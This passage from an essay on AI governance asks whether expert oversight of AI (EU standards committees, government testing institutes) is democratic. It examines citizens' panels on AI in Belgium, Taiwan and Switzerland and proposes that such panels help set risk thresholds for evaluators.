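Even the meaning of "risk" could be disputed. International standards for managing AI already existed, and European committees often adopt international standards to save time. But Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that these standards mostly deal with risks to an organisation and its objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank that followed the international approach might record a discriminatory loan model chiefly as a threat to its reputation.

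EU law requires standards bodies to encourage consumer groups, trade unions and other social interests to take part, and the EU pays for a few European organisations to do so. These organisations can comment on drafts, but only the national bodies can vote. Groups can also join a national delegation if they have the staff. Unver concludes from earlier research that participation remains limited, uneven and dependent on resources. Unver does not show that wider participation would have changed a particular standard, which would be hard to establish while so many standards are unfinished.

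For years people usually had to buy a harmonised standard to read it. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing these standards because they form part of EU law. The ruling makes finished standards easier to check, but it does little to show what the committee disagreed about or whose views were rejected.

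Elected politicians keep some formal control over the standards. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, and the Commission can refuse to list it or remove it from the list. Under Article 41, the Commission can also write "common specifications" if the standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights. But to use these powers well, a member of parliament would have to find the one clause in a long technical document that determines what fairness means.

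The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards, and Unver reports that several core ones were still in development, with timelines running into 2026. Companies complained that they could not prepare for duties whose details did not yet exist. EU legislators then postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to hiring software and similar systems from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028, a year later than planned.

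Elected bodies voted for that delay, but the committee's lateness left them with unattractive choices. They could enforce vague duties, have the Commission write the details in a hurry, or wait. Job applicants will wait 16 more months for the law's protection, partly because a committee they had no part in choosing missed its deadline. Of all the arrangements for overseeing AI, this one comes closest to what the critics describe, and many of the experts involved do not work for the public.

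### When outsiders can check the experts

Expert oversight isn't undemocratic merely because most people cannot follow a technical standard or an evaluation of a frontier model. Airline passengers don't understand how their aircraft works either. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects instead to blind deference, which means having to obey decisions made by others over whom one has no control. People can defer to experts without doing so blindly if they can demand reasons, challenge a decision and get it changed.

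Lafont also doubts that experts can get better results by bypassing the public. Policies depend on people's cooperation, and citizens who have never heard a convincing reason for a rule may ignore it or vote to repeal it. Monitoring AI after release, for example, depends on nurses, engineers and ordinary users being willing to report what went wrong.

American aviation meets Lafont's standard because Congress was able to find out what the FAA had missed in the 737 MAX and change the rules on delegation, though only after two crashes.

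In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano explains how such checks can work. Expertise comes in degrees, and people whose levels of knowledge differ only a little can understand one another. A member of parliament may be unable to judge a cyber evaluation, but an adviser with a computing degree can read the report, and a university researcher whom the adviser trusts can repeat the test. A bad mistake by the evaluator would go unnoticed only if all of them missed it.

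How far outsiders can check the experts depends on rules about secrecy and access, which a legislature can change. A researcher can repeat a published test on a downloadable model, but not on an unreleased one. The NSA's classified benchmark allows almost no outside checking, since a university researcher can see neither the questions nor the scores.

The leak of Anthropic's draft bill shows how quickly outsiders can act when they have something to read. Only a small number of congressional offices had seen the text before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Lawyers and writers criticized it in detail over the weekend, and by 20 October the company had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. However, a bill is much easier to read than a model's test results, and these critics were specialists too.

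Experts can also mislead the public by appearing to agree more than they do. Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, argues in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) that pressure on scientific committees to present a single view can hide uncertainty and disagreement that citizens need to know about. The majority rule of the EU's scientific panel on AI has this weakness. If 30 of the 60 members thought a model dangerous, the panel would send no warning, and officials might be reassured by that. Publishing the vote and the minority's reasons would take little effort. The office could then decide for itself whether a vote of 30 or 50 per cent justified a closer look.

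### Delegation, and what happens without it

Christiano's answer to guardianship is a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims and experts find the means. Kalkar and colleagues propose much the same division, in which lawmakers set criteria covering how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much autonomy the system has, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

Douglas's rat liver example shows why Christiano's division between lawmakers and evaluators can't be fully maintained. Lawmakers can put the word "severe" in a statute, but an evaluator will still have to decide whether six months without a benefit is severe. No statute could settle every case in advance, and one that tried would be out of date when the next model came out. Christiano's division works better as a way to decide who should make the final decision. Evaluators would make the small judgements and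 disclose them, and send the large ones back to people who answer to voters.

Delegation on those terms is democratic in Dahl's sense, because the public can take back the power it has delegated. But political control over experts can also undermine democracy by leaving voters less informed, as when the White House reportedly told the American testing centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. A legislature needs to be able to overrule an agency's decisions or change its instructions, but no one should be able to suppress the agency's evidence.

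The public seems to favour delegating to experts. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes independent verification, in which 56 per cent of Americans would entrust the development of AI safeguards to "independent subject matter experts". This is some evidence that people do not feel expert oversight takes away their rights. But the survey does not give experts authority, because respondents cannot use their answers to limit what the experts may decide, or withdraw those answers when the experts decide badly.

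The most practical reply to the critics is that closing a government's testing institute would not return any decisions to citizens. Developers would still set the pass marks in their own safety frameworks, and their own staff would decide whether a new model had met them. Illinois already comes close to this arrangement, since its auditors check whether a developer has followed a framework that the developer wrote. Voters can't replace a company's safety team the way they can replace a government that runs a bad institute.

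This is a good reason to prefer public experts to private ones, but it doesn't give public experts a mandate to decide as they see fit. It is also an argument against Europe's standards committees, where company employees do much of the work that the reply would give to public servants.

The critics' premise about values is the most secure, since neither better tests nor reported probabilities remove every value judgement. The premises that experts make the choices and that outsiders cannot check them are true in some cases and false in others. Both are true when the director of the NSA sets a secret threshold, so it follows in that case that experts rule without authority. That conclusion fails for California's figure of 50 people, where neither premise is true, because legislators debated the figure in public and could change it again next year.

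AISI's choice of which dangers to test is harder to classify. No statute tells it to study cyberattacks before, say, the effects of chatbots on children. AISI cannot block a model, but its choice can still affect policy, because ministers are unlikely to act on a danger that nobody has measured. Parliament could require AISI to publish a yearly list of the risks it had considered and decided not to test, with its reasons. MPs could then vote to give one of those risks higher priority, without having to test anything themselves.

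## Citizens' panels on AI: public deliberation beside expert testing

MPs could tell evaluators which dangers to study, but few MPs can spend several days on one question. On a citizens' panel, a small group of people chosen by lottery can. Governments have used such panels, also known as citizens' assemblies or mini-publics, to get advice on abortion, climate change and lately AI. No government is known to have asked one to set limits for AI evaluators, but earlier panels give some idea of whether that would work.

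### How a panel works

Organisers send invitations to thousands of random addresses or phone numbers, and most people ignore them. The organisers then hold a second lottery among those who reply, weighted so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Specialists, ideally with opposing views, brief the members. The members then talk in small groups, where a trained facilitator stops the most confident from dominating. The panel votes on its recommendations, and the authority replies to them.

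Three recent panels followed most of these steps:

| | Belgium, 2024 | Taiwan, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Foreign ministry | Digital ministry, with two universities | Two universities |
| Invitations | 16,200 | 200,000 text messages | 7,000 |
| Replies | 1,170 volunteers | 1,760 valid answers | 177 volunteers |
| Members | 60 | 447 | 40 |
| Time | Six days | One afternoon | Four days |
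| Question | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should leaders focus on for five years? | How can AI help to counter false information and deepfakes? | What are the main issues AI raises, and what should be done? |

The second lottery can't fully correct for who replies to the first. In Switzerland only 2.5 per cent of those invited were willing to attend. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 49 per cent of these volunteers had a degree, compared with 44 per cent of all survey respondents. The weighted draw reduced the share to 37.5 per cent, but it could not adjust for traits the organisers had not measured.

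Belgium sent half of its invitations to people in less favourable circumstances, who volunteer less often. To make attendance easier, it paid each member €320 and arranged childcare. All 60 members came to the first session, and only three dropped out.

### What the panels recommended and what happened next

Belgium held its panel during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), sets out the panel's nine messages. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, suggested a "robot tax" to pay for training, and warned that a few powerful companies could endanger democracy. The organisers had asked for a broad vision and deliberately left out how the technology works, so the messages contain little that an evaluator could measure.

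The organisers presented the results to politicians, companies and a foundation in May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). An official had promised to pass the members' work on to politicians, but this promise did not oblige anyone to respond. The work also came too late to influence the AI Act, which EU negotiators had agreed two months before the panel first met. A statement on Press Club Brussels acknowledged that EU policy did not sufficiently reflect the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment.

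Taiwan's panel dealt with a more immediate problem. Scammers were using deepfakes in online adverts, recalls Tang, the digital minister at the time. Members sat in groups of about ten and had to persuade the rest of their group before an idea could advance. They discussed how to balance self-regulation by large platforms with government oversight, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that makes advertising platforms disclose who paid for an advert and whether it contains a deepfake. The panel may have helped, but the scams had already created pressure for a law.

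Tang describes the 447 members as "statistically the same as the wider polity". That is doubtful, because Participedia reports that 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners.

The Swiss assembly came closest to addressing testing. Its 20 proposals included a federal AI office and an independent audit body to check whether AI users and providers followed ethical rules. It also wanted politicians, experts and citizens to assess together how well the country carried out its AI strategy.

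Another proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, a federal technical university, as one possible recipient. EPFL's AI centre had organised and helped fund the assembly, and one of its professors gave the opening briefing. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted more research anyway. Even so, an organiser that could gain from the recommendations should leave the briefing to others. No public authority had promised to respond to the proposals.

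### Forums run by AI companies

AI companies have consulted more people than these governments did. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI on public input, describes several examples. In 2022 Meta held online discussions about bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. A model trained on their answers was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

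Public input improved that model, but Anthropic decided how to use that input. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) note in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic used only one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Landemore adds that in January 2026 the company published new principles written by a small internal team, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself.

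Ovadya and colleagues rank such exercises by how much power the organiser gives up. At the lowest level the organiser decides alone, and at the next it listens to advice. Above that, the public's decision stands unless the organiser vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. Higher still, the organiser has no veto. Neither the company forums nor the three public panels went beyond the advisory level.

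They differ more in who can change the question. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* criticizes companies for setting the agenda and often excluding key questions. Anthropic, for instance, asked people how its model should behave, but not whether to release it. A legislature can ask a panel whether a model should be released, and voters can vote against a government that refuses to ask.

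### Changes of mind, and the influence of speakers

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed considerably on some statements:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

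Swiss members also became more favourable to AI. These are changes of opinion. Neither set of published results includes a test of what members learned, though other panels have tested this. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell studied about 300 people who spent a weekend in 1994 discussing crime in Britain. Members answered more factual questions correctly afterwards, and fewer thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime.

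Members' new opinions may depend on who briefed them. Petit and Oleart observed the Belgian panel for *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026). They report that most of its more than 40 experts came from universities, consulting and business, and that none were critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers thought members had become too critical of AI, so they changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the panel. Members filled in the second questionnaire after that session, so nobody can tell how much of their new trust came from the choice of speakers.

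Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was "citizenwashing", a way to present policies that suit large technology companies as the public's choice. Their evidence of one-sided briefing is strong, but their account of the result is less convincing. They describe the panel's economic ideas as mostly about private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business, but the panel's own report also includes the robot tax and the warning about monopolies, which technology companies are unlikely to have asked for.

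Organisers could measure the influence of speakers by splitting a panel at random and comparing how the two halves vote. Developers would choose most of the speakers for one half, and their critics would choose most for the other. With 30 people in each half, only a large difference would show up, but large differences matter most. None of the three AI panels did this.

### Are panels too slow, and does anyone listen?

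A panel that meets over two months can judge how much danger is acceptable, because people's views on that probably change more slowly than AI models do, but it cannot judge a model that its developer will replace soon afterwards. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that experts diagnose incidents, while panels state the public's values, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether officials kept to them. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its models, which was too little time for any panel to meet, but a limit set beforehand could have required the government to publish its reasons within a month.

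Landemore suggests a faster approach, in which companies use their chatbots to consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions with each other, and citizens' assemblies in each country and a global assembly would follow. The first stage is the weakest, because the companies under discussion would collect and summarise the answers. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to omit uncommon views. If 200 people out of 10,000 raise a problem that affects one neighbourhood, the summary may not mention it. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy, so the later stages could replace it.

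Governments also ignore panels. In 2019 France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention "without a filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals, but according to Ter-Minassian, the resulting law weakened several of the main ones. Panels without official backing have even less influence on ministers. Connected by Data, a campaign group, ran a People's Panel on AI in England during the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's members called for a global governing body for AI. The British government had not commissioned the panel and had no obligation to respond.

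A law can at least require a parliament to respond to citizens' panels. In Belgium's small German-speaking community, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for panels since 2019. The regional parliament must discuss each panel's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

### Lafont's objection to rule by a few citizens

Lafont opposes blind deference to citizens' panels as well as to experts. In a passage that Petit and Oleart quote, she writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". Most people would have to accept the decisions of strangers whom they had not elected and could not remove. The members' initial resemblance to the public does not justify such deference, because the discussion changes them. The Belgian members came to trust AI much more, but other Belgians had not heard the same arguments and had no reason to adopt the panel's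 conclusions.

Small panels can also get the majority wrong by chance. If 45 per cent of the public would support a proposal after hearing the arguments, a perfectly random panel of 60 would still vote in favour about 18 per cent of the time. A panel of 447 would do so less than 2 per cent of the time, but giving so many people several days of discussion is harder.

This is a strong argument against letting a panel make the final decision, but not against letting it propose one. Lafont herself supports panels that start a wider debate or challenge an existing policy. In Ireland, for example, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and about 66 per cent of voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum.

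An Irish parliamentary committee wants a citizens' assembly on AI and other digital technology. It asked for one in its first report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Committees, hearings and people with direct experience

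Parliamentary committees already question AI evaluators, and they have advantages that citizens' panels lack. Voters can remove committee members, and many committees can summon witnesses. But committee members have to think about their parties and the next election, which makes it harder for them than for unelected panel members to say openly how many deaths a policy should risk.

In principle, anyone can speak at a public hearing, but hearings favour organisations that can pay someone to prepare and attend. Brazil held hearings and seminars on its AI bill before the Senate passed it in December 2024. Ter-Minassian points out that it is unclear whether the public's comments changed the bill.

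People harmed by AI systems need seats of their own, because a lottery will usually miss them. If one adult in 500 has wrongly lost a benefit because of a faulty system, a random panel of 60 has about an 11 per cent chance of including any of them. They could brief the panel and help evaluators design tests. They should not set the limits alone, since a rule that was too strict would hurt other people.

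Manchester Metropolitan University recruited nine Greater Manchester residents at community events, gave them two days of training, and held four sessions in which they questioned businesses and researchers about particular AI products. Members said they became more confident asking such questions. The university did not choose them by lot, so they could not speak for the wider public, but their experience shows that people without technical backgrounds can learn to question developers.

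### How a panel could set limits for evaluators

A panel could propose limits, a legislature could adopt them, and evaluators could test AI systems against them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang explain why evaluators need limits from outside the industry. If companies choose both the evaluators and the thresholds, a favourable report will not reassure their rivals, let alone a rival government.

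The choice between a loose, a middle and a strict pass mark for dangerous models would suit a panel. Members would see how many dangerous models each mark releases and how many safe ones it blocks. They would hear from people who might suffer from either mistake, including patients waiting for a treatment and hospital staff who would have to handle an attack. Each member would then say privately how many times worse they think it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one.

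In the example of 100 models, the strict mark makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is at least nine times as bad. If the middle answer were 20, the panel would recommend the strict mark. If it were eight or ten, the panel should report that the result was close, because replacing a few members could have reversed it. Publishing the full range of answers would show legislators how much the members disagreed.

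The legislature would debate the proposal and could change it, but would have to explain any changes. Evaluators would report every year on how their tests performed against the limit and which of the panel's priorities they could not yet measure. They should keep part of their budget for dangers the panel did not choose, because evaluators may be the first to notice a new danger.

Governments and universities have tried some of these steps, but nobody is known to have tried them all together:

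| Step | Who would do it | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose which dangers matter most | Citizens' panel | Yes, in broad terms, in all three AI panels |
| Propose how much risk to accept | Citizens' panel | No known case for AI |
| Debate and adopt the limit | Legislature | For floods in the Netherlands, and roughly for AI in California |
| Test systems and publish the results | Public evaluator | Yes, by AISI, but not against limits set by law |
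| Question the evaluators about their report | Legislature and a new panel | By MPs, while the Manchester panel questioned developers |

Britain could try the whole sequence without giving AISI any new powers. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI. The assembly's first task could be to propose the level of hacking ability at which AISI must warn Parliament about a model. AISI already runs the tests, and MPs could adopt the threshold by resolution. The organisers should give each half of the assembly different speakers. If the two halves then proposed very different thresholds, MPs would know to debate further before adopting either.
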